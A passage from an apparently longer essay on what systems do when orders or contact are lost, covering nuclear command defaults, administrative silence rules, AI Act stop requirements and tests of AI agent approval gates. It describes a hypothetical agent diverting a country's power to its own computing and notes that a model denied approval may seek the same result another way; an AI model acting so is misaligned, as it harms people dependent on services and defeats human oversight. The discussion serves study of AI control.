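The memorandum also overstates the safety of the launch, which it describes as free of "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. Soviet commanders who learned that American bombers were on their way could not have known that the crews would turn back, and might have launched their own forces. In April 1958 the Soviet government complained publicly about such flights. Keeping armed bombers in the air also risked accidents. B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material both times.

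Positive control works because a bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back on the way. A ballistic missile cannot turn back after launch, which is why the memorandum argues against launching missiles on uncertain warning. Once missiles became the main weapon, a force could no longer set out before the decision came. It had to survive on the ground or under the sea until then, and planners had to consider that the decision might never come.

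### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on four submarines, one of which is normally at sea and hidden. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, with instructions for the commander. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) explains that the crew opens the letter only if it determines that Britain has been attacked and no orders are coming. Otherwise officials destroy the letters unread when the next prime minister takes office.

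According to TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the letter applies only if both the prime minister and a designated second person are dead or incapacitated. As long as either can reach the submarine, the ordinary chain of command continues.

Forces News lists four instructions that a letter is thought to contain:

- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- use your own judgement
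- put the submarine under US or Australian command, if possible

Nobody outside the process can confirm the list of options. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* reports that in 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, the Ministry of Defence replied to a freedom-of-information request that it held no information about them. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters may matter less than their fame suggests.

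A British submarine crew's response to silence therefore depends on the instructions the prime minister left, perhaps years earlier and without knowing who would attack Britain or why. An order to retaliate is of limited use if the crew cannot tell who fired. A prime minister who wanted the decision to reflect the circumstances would have to choose the third option, which gives one naval officer a decision that normally belongs to the head of government.

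Before the letter matters, the crew has to establish that the government is gone. One well-known test is whether BBC radio is still broadcasting its morning news programme, *Today*. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* takes this story from a 2002 book review in the London Review of Books. Not hearing the programme would be poor evidence by itself, since a strike, a power cut or a faulty aerial on the submarine could also be the cause. The actual procedure is secret and presumably uses several independent signs.

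A submarine crew that receives no order has time to investigate. A missile in a silo may have to be launched within minutes or be destroyed, but a submarine that the enemy cannot find loses little by waiting for days. The crew can listen on other frequencies, try foreign stations and see whether contact returns. Two of the four questions used for every case are how soon delay causes harm and how hard the action is to reverse. Here delay would take exceptionally long to cause harm and a launch is exceptionally hard to reverse, so both answers favour a slow decision. The commander's main disadvantage is isolation, because transmitting to ask for information could reveal the submarine's position.

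The arrangement works only if the crew can fire without a code from ashore. British submarines reportedly have no lock that requires one, since an attack that destroyed the government would probably also kill the people who held the code. The main protection against an unauthorised launch is therefore the crew itself, because several members must act together to launch.

### What is known about Perimeter

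Perimeter is a Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership. Its best-documented part is a set of command missiles that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio directly to the nuclear missiles below, in case the attack has cut the ordinary communication lines and killed the officers who would relay the orders.

The Soviet Union tested its Perimeter system on November 13, 1984. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed the test from interviews with Russian designers and US officials, and describes it in his New York Times op-ed *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article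 about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system. The article calls it "partially automatic".

The test showed that an order could travel from a bunker to a missile without a local crew. It could not show what would trigger the order in a war, and the witnesses disagree about that.

Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told them in 1992 that Russia had a system, triggered by light, radioactivity and blast pressure, that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. A year later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told them that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it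 "never was realized".

Both records are summaries from notes, so part of the contradiction may come from what the interviewers wrote down. The men may also have been describing different things. According to Rijmenants (2010), Vitalii Kataev, an official who had advised the Communist Party leadership on arms, described the "Dead Hand" as one of two triggers for the command missiles. If Kataev was right, Perimeter could have gone into service with a human trigger while the automatic one remained only a design, although people used the name "Dead Hand" for both.

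A document from the time supports that reading. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) publishes the passage and concludes that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system. A senior official is unlikely to have complained about neglect of the proposal if the system was already operating. His complaint is better evidence than recollections from the 1990s, though it doesn't rule out a later change.

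Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the most careful account of how authority would pass downwards:

1. In peacetime, the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the leadership suspects an attack, it can send a preliminary command, which connects the system but does not order a launch.
3. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. The post must confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost.
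4. If these conditions hold, the reserve post may send the order, including through the command missiles.

Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom the people at the reserve post would have. He concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated in an automatic mode and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. In Blair's 1993 account, people have less discretion. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic.

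The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject, called the officers a "human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). He also described a dispute over whether they would release the missiles without hesitation, as they trained to, or deliberate first. An officer who must turn a key when three lamps light up decides very little. No public source has settled whether the crew had to judge the evidence, which matters more than whether a crew was there.

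Perimeter's current condition is also uncertain, though Podvig expects that Russia's basic command procedures have stayed much the same. Even a mention of the system can still provoke a response. In August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known, President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

### The argument for a default that acts

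If a nuclear force does nothing without an order, an enemy can try to disarm it by killing the few people who can give one. Retaliating by default removes the reward for such an attack. Engineers would call the bombers' procedure fail-safe, and strategists call its opposite fail-deadly, meaning that a loss of command leads to a launch.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains 100 if a strike on the leadership prevents retaliation and loses 1,000 if it does not. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 9%. If the force waits for orders and there is a 5% chance that a leader survives to give them, the attacker has a reason to strike. If a surviving crew would retaliate half the time, the attacker no longer has that reason, and making retaliation certain would add nothing. A British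 letter whose contents nobody knows could therefore be enough to deter this attacker.

A more reckless attacker, or one who believes that war is coming anyway, might be deterred only by a higher chance of retaliation. Once the bombs have fallen, retaliation saves none of the people it was meant to protect, so a crew may decide not to kill millions more. The strongest reason for full automation is that it removes the doubt about whether the crew will retaliate. But the crew's ability to refuse is valuable if they are the last people who could notice a mistake.

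Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the default, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. With Belyakov's automatic system, the adversary would have been notified when someone switched it on. Hoffman told ABC that the Soviets hid Perimeter because they feared the United States would try to disable it, and that the system was meant to relieve pressure on ageing Soviet leaders. A leader who saw an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the missiles were real, someone else would retaliate, and if the radar had detected a flock of geese, nothing would happen.

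This second argument is in some ways better than the first, because it works even if the enemy doesn't know about the system. Blair had called for an end to such systems in 1993, but ABC News quotes him as agreeing that Perimeter made a launch on a false warning less likely and in that sense made everyone safer. He still considered it a symptom of a grave danger, since both countries kept their missiles ready for quick launch.

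### How a lost connection could become a launch

The reply to these arguments is that if the default is to act, a communications fault could help start a nuclear war. RAND, an American research organisation, lists three paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict: Russia's Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack, a false alarm from an early-warning system, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

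Perimeter's reserve post needs the preliminary command and signs of nuclear explosions as well as the loss of contact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that during a crisis there is one chance in 10,000 of a false report of explosions and one in 100 of a technical fault that cuts off the leadership. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But if a tenth of the false reports come from events that also cut off the leadership, the chance of both rises to about one in 92,000, roughly eleven times as high.

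An earthquake could be such an event, since it shakes seismic sensors and breaks cables. When an interviewer for Hines and colleagues asked Korobushin about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and that someone would activate it only in a crisis. That limits how often an earthquake could matter, but it does not explain how the system would distinguish one from an attack. Surikov's design combined seismic, light and radiation sensors. An earthquake gives off no radiation, so requiring all three types to agree would help a good deal.

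A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, caused by an accident or by terrorists, would be harder to rule out. It would produce real light, blast and radiation and might cut off the leadership, even though no country had attacked. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders, if alive, might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion. A crew in a bunker could make the same choice only if it knew there had been just one explosion and its instructions allowed it to take that into account.

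One weakness of the crisis switch is that the default is most likely to be active when silence is least informative. A conventional war could easily lead someone to activate the system, and the enemy in that war may attack radio stations and command posts for ordinary military reasons. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly increased in a crisis.

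The United States accepted this too. Blair reported that US presidents had given some commanders authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They relied on people more than Perimeter did, but a loss of contact still gave the decision to a commander who would otherwise have had to wait for an order.

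### Human control when the human is out of reach

Governments have recently promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, mostly because of concern about AI. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable one.

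US law contains a weaker version. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a stricter bill that would have barred spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it.

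None of these texts specifies what should happen when the responsible person cannot be reached. The wording Biden and Xi agreed on requires a human but does not specify which one. A British commander following a letter would satisfy it, and so would a Perimeter crew with real discretion. A government could even argue that a fully automatic system complies, because a person decided to switch it on. The US policy statement is narrower because it concerns the president's decisions, but it applies only once a president has made one. The law on presidential succession determines who takes over if the president dies, but that is little help to a crew that cannot reach any successor.

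A commitment could close this gap by stating that no machine may issue a launch order after a loss of contact, whatever its sensors show and whoever activated it. It would ban the automatic Dead Hand but still allow the letters, the bunker crew and positive control. By the calculation above, a state that agreed to it would lose little deterrence, since a surviving crew that might retaliate is usually enough to deter an attack. But other states would find it hard to verify, because a banned system may differ from a permitted one by a few lines of software in a bunker.

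Even this rule would not cover an AI system that only advises. A program might combine the sensor readings and report to the crew, with 98% confidence, that the leadership is dead. The officers would still have to turn the keys, but if they had as little other information as the Patriot crew had in 2003, their decision would depend on the program's estimate. A nuclear crew would need at least one way to check for surviving leaders that does not rely on the program, and instructions for what to do if the check contradicts the program's report.

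## Public administration: what official silence means

Someone who hears nothing from a permit office can usually look up what the silence means, whereas a submarine crew that hears nothing has to guess why. This is because legislatures have long written rules for decisions that never come. Some rules grant the permit once the deadline passes, and others treat the application as refused. Welfare offices also need a rule for when they write to a claimant and get no reply.

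These rules still apply when an AI system stops partway through a file. The deadline keeps running, so the case may be settled by law before any official notices the delay.

### When the office does not answer

ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as a refusal, from a positive one, in which it counts as approval. Most legal systems use both, for different kinds of application.

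A court usually needs a decision to review, so without a rule on silence an office could block an applicant forever by never deciding. The negative model prevents this by treating silence as a refusal, which the applicant can appeal. But the applicant still bears the consequences of the delay and has to go to court without knowing the office's reasons.

The EU chose the positive model for many businesses in *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), the Services Directive. Article 13 requires an office that authorises a service to publish in advance how long it will take. The office may extend that period once if the case is complex, but must notify the applicant, with reasons, before the original period ends. If the deadline passes without a response, Article 13(4) treats the authorisation as granted, which makes this an act-unless-vetoed rule with the office holding the veto. The office must also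 acknowledge every application and, where this rule applies, explain that silence will mean approval.

Deemed approval shifts the risk of delay from the applicant to the public. The directive therefore allows other arrangements for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", which include the legitimate interests of third parties. A language school that opens unchecked will probably do no harm before an inspector visits, but a firm that removes asbestos could irreversibly expose a whole street in that time.

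The time limit starts to run only when the applicant has submitted every document, so an office that is running late can gain time by finding that a document is missing. The directive limits this tactic by requiring the office to tell the applicant as quickly as possible what is missing and how that affects the time limit.

France changed its general rule from the negative model to the positive one. Under a law of 2000, quoted in a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, more than two months of silence meant refusal unless a special rule provided otherwise. *Loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2013), a summary by the Paris public hospital group AP-HP, explains that under the law of November 12, 2013, two months of silence now mean acceptance. The new rule took effect for the state a year later and for local authorities in November 2015. According to another question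 in the Assemblée nationale, its aim is to make offices answer promptly.

The exceptions soon outnumbered the cases that followed the rule, with only about 1,200 of about 3,600 administrative procedures coming under the reform. Most claims for money stayed outside it, and separate decrees listed further exceptions for each ministry. Under the Ministère de la justice's *Décret no 2014-1277 du 23 octobre 2014* (2014), silence still means refusal for certain procedures because of the subject of the decision or for reasons of good administration. A report by the French Sénat called for an audit of the reform and fewer exceptions.

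Many of the exceptions are reasonable individually. Silence cannot set the amount of a grant, and nobody should receive a firearms licence because a clerk lost the file. But together they make the rule hard to use, because an applicant has to search a long list to learn what silence means. The count of procedures also doesn't show how many applications each rule affects, since one common procedure may receive more applications than a hundred rare ones.

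A wrong approval is easier to repair if the office notices it soon. French law now generally lets an office withdraw an unlawful approval within four months. After that, the applicant can rely on it, even if no official ever read the application.

### When the citizen does not answer

Ending a benefit can do more immediate harm than delaying a permit, because the recipient may be living on it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a procedure that let the city stop their payments before giving them a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, question the witnesses against them and receive a reasoned decision from someone impartial.

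The Court accepted that under this default the city would pay some people who did not qualify, and would rarely recover the money because they had none. But an eligible family could lose its home while waiting for the hearing, and back payments months later would not get it back.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. These benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought recipients were less likely to be destitute without them. It also expected fewer errors, because the decisions relied largely on written medical evidence. The Court weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's costs. These factors overlap with the questions about how soon harm would occur and how serious a mistake would be.

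Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, moved from one default to the other in 2023. During the Covid-19 emergency, a federal rule largely stopped states from ending people's coverage. According to *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*, a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023. Some of these people no longer qualified, and taxpayers paid for their coverage.

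From April 2023, states again reviewed the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid, a process known as the unwinding. A state first tried to confirm eligibility from records it already had, such as wage data. If it couldn't, it sent the person a form or asked for documents. Coverage could end if the state received no reply.

States renewed Medicaid coverage for more than 56 million people and ended it for more than 25 million, according to the final count by KFF (2024), a health policy research organisation. About 17 million of those who lost coverage (69%) lost it for paperwork or procedural reasons. ABC 17 News' *20 million people lost their Medicaid coverage in the last year* gives typical causes, such as a form that went to an old address or was hard to understand.

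A procedural termination means the state ended coverage without establishing whether the person still qualified, so the 69% is not an error rate. Some people had found insurance through a job and ignored the form. Others were still eligible, and KFF's *Despite increases in Medicaid/CHIP enrollment overall in most states* gives some evidence of this for children. Child enrolment fell in 12 states and the share of children without insurance rose in 2023, even though Medicaid's income limits are more generous for children than for adults.

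The result also varied by state. In Montana, 57% of completed renewals ended in a loss of coverage, compared with 12% in North Carolina. KFF attributes the variation to several factors, including renewal procedures and expansions of eligibility in some states.

Software caused some of the wrongful terminations. In August 2023, federal officials warned that automatic renewal systems in some states were checking whole households instead of individuals. If a parent's eligibility was uncertain, the system sent the family a request for paperwork, even when the state's records showed that the child qualified. When the family did not reply, the child lost coverage too. About 30 states reported the problem, and nearly half a million people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

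As with a lost message in the grid company's control room, the system treated people who never received the renewal letter the same as people who ignored it. Many could get their coverage back. Fortune (2024) reported that millions of people had re-enrolled or signed up for the first time while the unwinding was still under way. Medicaid could often pay medical bills from a coverage gap afterwards, but that did not help someone who had gone without insulin because the pharmacy required payment up front.

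| Rule | Who is silent | What follows | Who bears the cost | Can anyone repair a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French general rule before the reform | The office | Refusal | The applicant | Yes, on appeal, but the lost time is gone |
| Services Directive | The office | Approval | The public and third parties | Often, if the activity has not yet caused harm |
| *Goldberg* | The office, until the hearing | Payments continue | Taxpayers | Seldom, but the loss is limited to the payments |
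| Medicaid renewals, 2023–24 | The person enrolled | Coverage may end | The person enrolled | The coverage, yes, but not every missed treatment |

An invented example shows why the law might favour continued payment. A household receives 600 a month, and a review of its eligibility takes one month. If the office keeps paying and the household does not qualify, the state loses 600. If the office stops paying and the household does qualify, the household loses 3,000 through late rent, debt and a missed repair that leads to someone losing a job. Continuing to pay has the lower expected loss unless the household is more than about 83% likely to be ineligible.

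A six-month review raises the state's potential loss to 3,600 and, if the household's loss stays the same, lowers the threshold to about 45%. The household's loss would probably grow too, but a slow review still weakens the case for paying. A rule that continues payments therefore needs a deadline for the review, so that temporary payments don't become permanent.

### What the AI rules require

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk AI systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Ordinary building permits are not on the list, so software that processes them may fall outside the requirements that follow.

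Article 14's stop button must bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". For benefits software, whether the state is safe depends mostly on whether payments continue. If they do, the office may have weeks to finish the cases by hand. If each payment needs a fresh approval from the AI, stopping the AI the day before rent is due could do serious harm.

Under the Act, the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, has to build the stop function. The deployer, the organisation using the system, has to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to order anyone to press the stop button. A benefits agency can press it as the system's user, but its regulator can't.

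Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. An office may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes this hold-for-approval with two approvals. The rule is appropriate because a mistake could put the wrong person in jail. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a wrong match is likely to do the most harm in these areas.

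Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. The article therefore permits a provider to plan a fallback but does not plainly require one.

These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 14 will not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes them.

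The main rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose use in government decisions could have significant effects. Mondaq lists seven minimum practices, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring, operator training and human oversight. According to the National Law Review, agencies must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions.

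OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that is not performing at an appropriate level. They must also stop or pause any high-impact system that does not comply with the minimum practices, unless they have a waiver. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance, and that they must disclose the waivers they grant.

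M-25-21 may no longer apply in full in October 2026. OMB can change or replace its memoranda without Congress, and M-25-21 replaced one that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. An agency should confirm the current text before it bases a shutdown procedure on it.

An agency that plans to discontinue a system also needs a plan for the cases the system is handling. If an agency pauses a program with 40,000 open claims, someone has to find out which claims the program finished, which it never opened and which it left partly checked. A claimant can appeal a bad decision, but a claimant whose file is stuck has no decision to appeal unless another law treats the agency's silence as one.

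### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules, he had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand, and decided the disputed cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself.

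He removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. He did not count apologies, later corrections or withdrawals after the harm was complete as stops. Companies, public agencies, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cut-offs inside the system for the other 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 cases and technology as missing in 126. By contrast, for systems that act autonomously over several steps, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

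Australia's "robodebt" system, which calculated welfare debts automatically, shows how hard such cases can be to classify. Perez counts it as stopped by a court because a judge set aside one of its debts in 2019, but by then the government had already stopped raising debts by that method.

The 80% covers only reported incidents, so it is not the share of all harmful AI systems that nobody stops. A quick, quiet stop may prevent the harm that would have led to a report. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in only about 80% of the retained incidents, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The large legal share depends heavily on his rules, which treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, even though technology can't reliably screen such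 content in advance either.

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean instruments provide a way to stop a system in operation. None of the forty specifies the order of steps for a stop, although shutting down an agent may require a set sequence, as shutting down a chemical plant does.

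Perez's total of forty depends on what he chose to count. It does not include M-25-21, which tells federal agencies to pause AI that does not comply. He also leaves out laws that are not specifically about AI, which excludes the rule in *Goldberg*, though that rule may protect a family whose claim is stuck more than a stop button would.

### Restoring the service

In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent controls how a country distributes its energy. It diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. After someone stops the agent, the plants take several days to recover, and the population has no other supply. Part of this has already happened without AI, when a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

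Suppose the country has two days of stored water and the plants need five days to recover. The shortage then lasts three days. Stopping the agent an hour sooner might shorten it by an hour, while storing enough water for another day would shorten it by a day. The country needs both, but spending only on a faster stop button would do little for people without water.

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is interrupted. The minimum would differ by sector. For example, hospitals would need to triage patients, banks to authorise payments and utilities to keep water flowing. He argues that neither existing continuity law nor the AI rules impose such a duty. He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them.

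A benefits agency could define its minimum service as paying every current recipient the same amount as last month. It would need a recent list of names, amounts and bank details that the AI cannot alter, and staff who have practised making the payments from it. Some people would receive too much or too little, but the agency could correct most of these errors the following month.

### A case the AI will not finish

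Suppose an AI stops while renewing a claimant's housing benefit because two documents give different incomes. The office should treat the claim as undecided, keep paying the last confirmed amount and give the file to a caseworker with a deadline. The software should not automatically ask the claimant for more documents and end the benefit if no reply comes. That would repeat the Medicaid problem, this time with the claimant losing the benefit because a program stalled.

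A new applicant has no earlier payment to continue, so holding the case can do as much harm as refusing it. The office could make a small provisional payment to people who appear eligible from a few basic facts, and tell them whether it may ask for the money back. A caseworker should review the most urgent files first, such as those of people facing eviction.

Permits need a different rule because, under deemed approval, an application left undecided past the legal deadline is granted automatically. If a model declines to process an application because the building plans lack a fire exit, and nobody opens the file, the building may be approved anyway. The office should therefore transfer every unfinished case to an official well before the deadline. It can't count on an extension, because the Services Directive allows one for complex cases, and a software failure does not make a case complex.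 Where a wrong approval could cause irreversible harm, the legislature should exclude the procedure from deemed approval and give applicants a quick way to challenge a failure to decide.

The office also needs enough officials for this to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it receives 1,000 permit applications a month, its AI leaves 8% unfinished, and its officials can complete 80 of these cases a month, which is just enough to keep up. If a model update raises the unfinished share to 12%, the backlog grows by 40 cases a month and reaches 160, or two months of work, after four months. With a two-month limit and no change in staffing, cases that arrive after that begin to be approved by default.

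The office would see this coming if it counted unfinished cases every week. It should also count them by type, because a model that often stops on foreign documents or unusual families would make the people in those cases wait longer than everyone else. If the number rises too far, the office can stop sending new files to the AI and use a simpler program for the routine ones, leaving officials time for the rest.

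## AI agents that wait for approval or decline partway

A permit file that an AI leaves unfinished stays as it is until an official opens it. But an agent that sends payments or switches power lines may have several actions under way when it stops, and some may continue. Whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has done, what is still running and which steps are reversible.

### How agent software pauses

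Most agents run inside a framework, software that calls the language model, carries out the actions it proposes and tracks progress. When a step needs approval, the framework suspends it, saves the state of the run and sends a request to a person. The saved state includes the results so far and the place to continue from, so the person can answer seconds or days later.

If nobody answers an agent's request for approval before it times out, the system can refuse it, approve it or keep it open. The right choice depends on the action, so a single timeout rule for everything an agent does is too crude. For example, a request to read a public record could go ahead after ten minutes, while a request to delete a database should lapse.

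The software should also tell the model why it did not get approval. If the message is only "not approved", the model cannot determine whether an engineer objected or was away, and it may try to get the same result another way.

### Actions that continue during a pause

An official who clicks "reject" assumes that the action has not happened. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested that assumption on six open-source agent frameworks, using four requirements. Consequential actions should wait while a run is waiting for a decision, a rejected action should never happen, an action should not happen twice when the run resumes, and nothing more should happen after a cancellation or a timeout. None of the six frameworks met all the requirements that applied to it.

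Khan was testing the frameworks, so he used no language model, which would have added randomness. Each test was the smallest program that could show a particular failure. A simulated action wrote a line in a log at the moment a real one would have become irrevocable. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three computing environments.

In the main test, an approval request and a consequential action ran side by side in one step. For example, an agent might ask for permission to pay a refund while emailing the customer that the refund is coming. The framework holds the refund, but the email goes out. The parallel action went ahead in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback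 only after the action, so it had no prior approval step to test. A faster rejection would not have helped, because the parallel action finished before the framework could accept any answer.

A developer could fairly reply that the framework paused exactly what it was told to pause, but Khan complains that the names and documentation of these features lead people to expect more. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the execution of the whole workflow.

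It is at least predictable which actions will take effect before approval. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the problem by giving each approval request its own step.

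| What the person does | What may happen anyway | Where Khan observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects an action | A parallel action has already taken effect | All five frameworks with a gate |
| Approves, so the run resumes | Work from earlier in the same step happens again | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Cancels the run | An action already under way finishes | All six, depending on how the action runs |
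| Relies on a time limit | The action finishes after the software reports a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft's framework |

CrewAI had a different fault, reporting the timeout only after the late action had finished. The OpenAI software avoided the problem by rejecting time limits on tools it could not interrupt, which suggests that the other failures are avoidable too.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for long-running processes that records every completed action. Temporal did not repeat completed actions after a restart, but a parallel action still ran during the pause. Its documentation contains no guarantee that a pause will prevent this.

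The leak occurs only if a model proposes the two actions together. Khan wrote ten tasks that made this possible. GPT-4o, an old model, combined the actions in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Llama 3.3 did so in 8% of runs overall but 90% on one task, while a DeepSeek model never did in 975 runs. When Khan connected models to the real frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, including every run in which the model had proposed the combination. But on more natural tasks from a public benchmark, the models made changes one at a time, so nothing leaked. An agency could therefore use an agent for months without a leak and have its first one after changing the model.

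Khan proposes routing every consequential action through a separate program, SoundGate. It holds each action until a decision is made, records rejections, ignores repeats and blocks anything from a cancelled run. It stopped every failure in his tests, provided that no action could bypass it. Khan is a single author promoting his own tool, but the tests behind his criticism are simple enough for others to repeat.

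By design, SoundGate does not guarantee that anyone will decide on an action it holds, so the grid company would still need a rule for what to do when an engineer does not answer.

### Emergency actions approved in advance

A gate that blocks by default can have exceptions, and *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes some for robots directed by a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times, and a separate program checks each action the model proposes against it. The robot does not carry out the action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, information about the robot is out of date or the checking program fails. The program gives a reason and may ask for clarification or a newly signed mission.

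This policy is fail-closed, and it works only if the robot has no other way to receive the model's commands. If the controller accepted commands directly whenever the checking program crashed, they would go unchecked just when something had gone wrong.

Blocking every action could also leave the robot stuck in a dangerous position if the checker, its clock or the network failed. The operator therefore authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, going to a marked safe position or calling for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each.

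Those conditions need as much thought as the actions. A robot arm should let go if it is crushing someone's hand, but not if it is holding a crate above someone's head. In one early test of AuthGuard-R, the policy was meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but it omitted that condition, so the checker approved a return that the designers did not want. Chepuri and Srivastava do not list the emergency set among their prototype's features, so it still needs testing.

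The grid company could adopt the same idea by authorising its agent, before the storm, to reverse the six switching steps without further approval. The company might require that the control room has been silent for a set time, the line is still overloaded and no repair crew has reached the substation. If the agent cannot confirm where the crew is, it must not reverse the steps.

### What users could stop and undo

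In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what the people involved in AI incidents could have done. They collected 695 incidents from two public repositories, including the one Perez used to count how often anyone stopped a harmful AI system, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They count chatbots and voice assistants as agents, and in about two thirds of the incidents the user took part in every step.

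Four of the 12 kinds concern stopping and undoing:

| Failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
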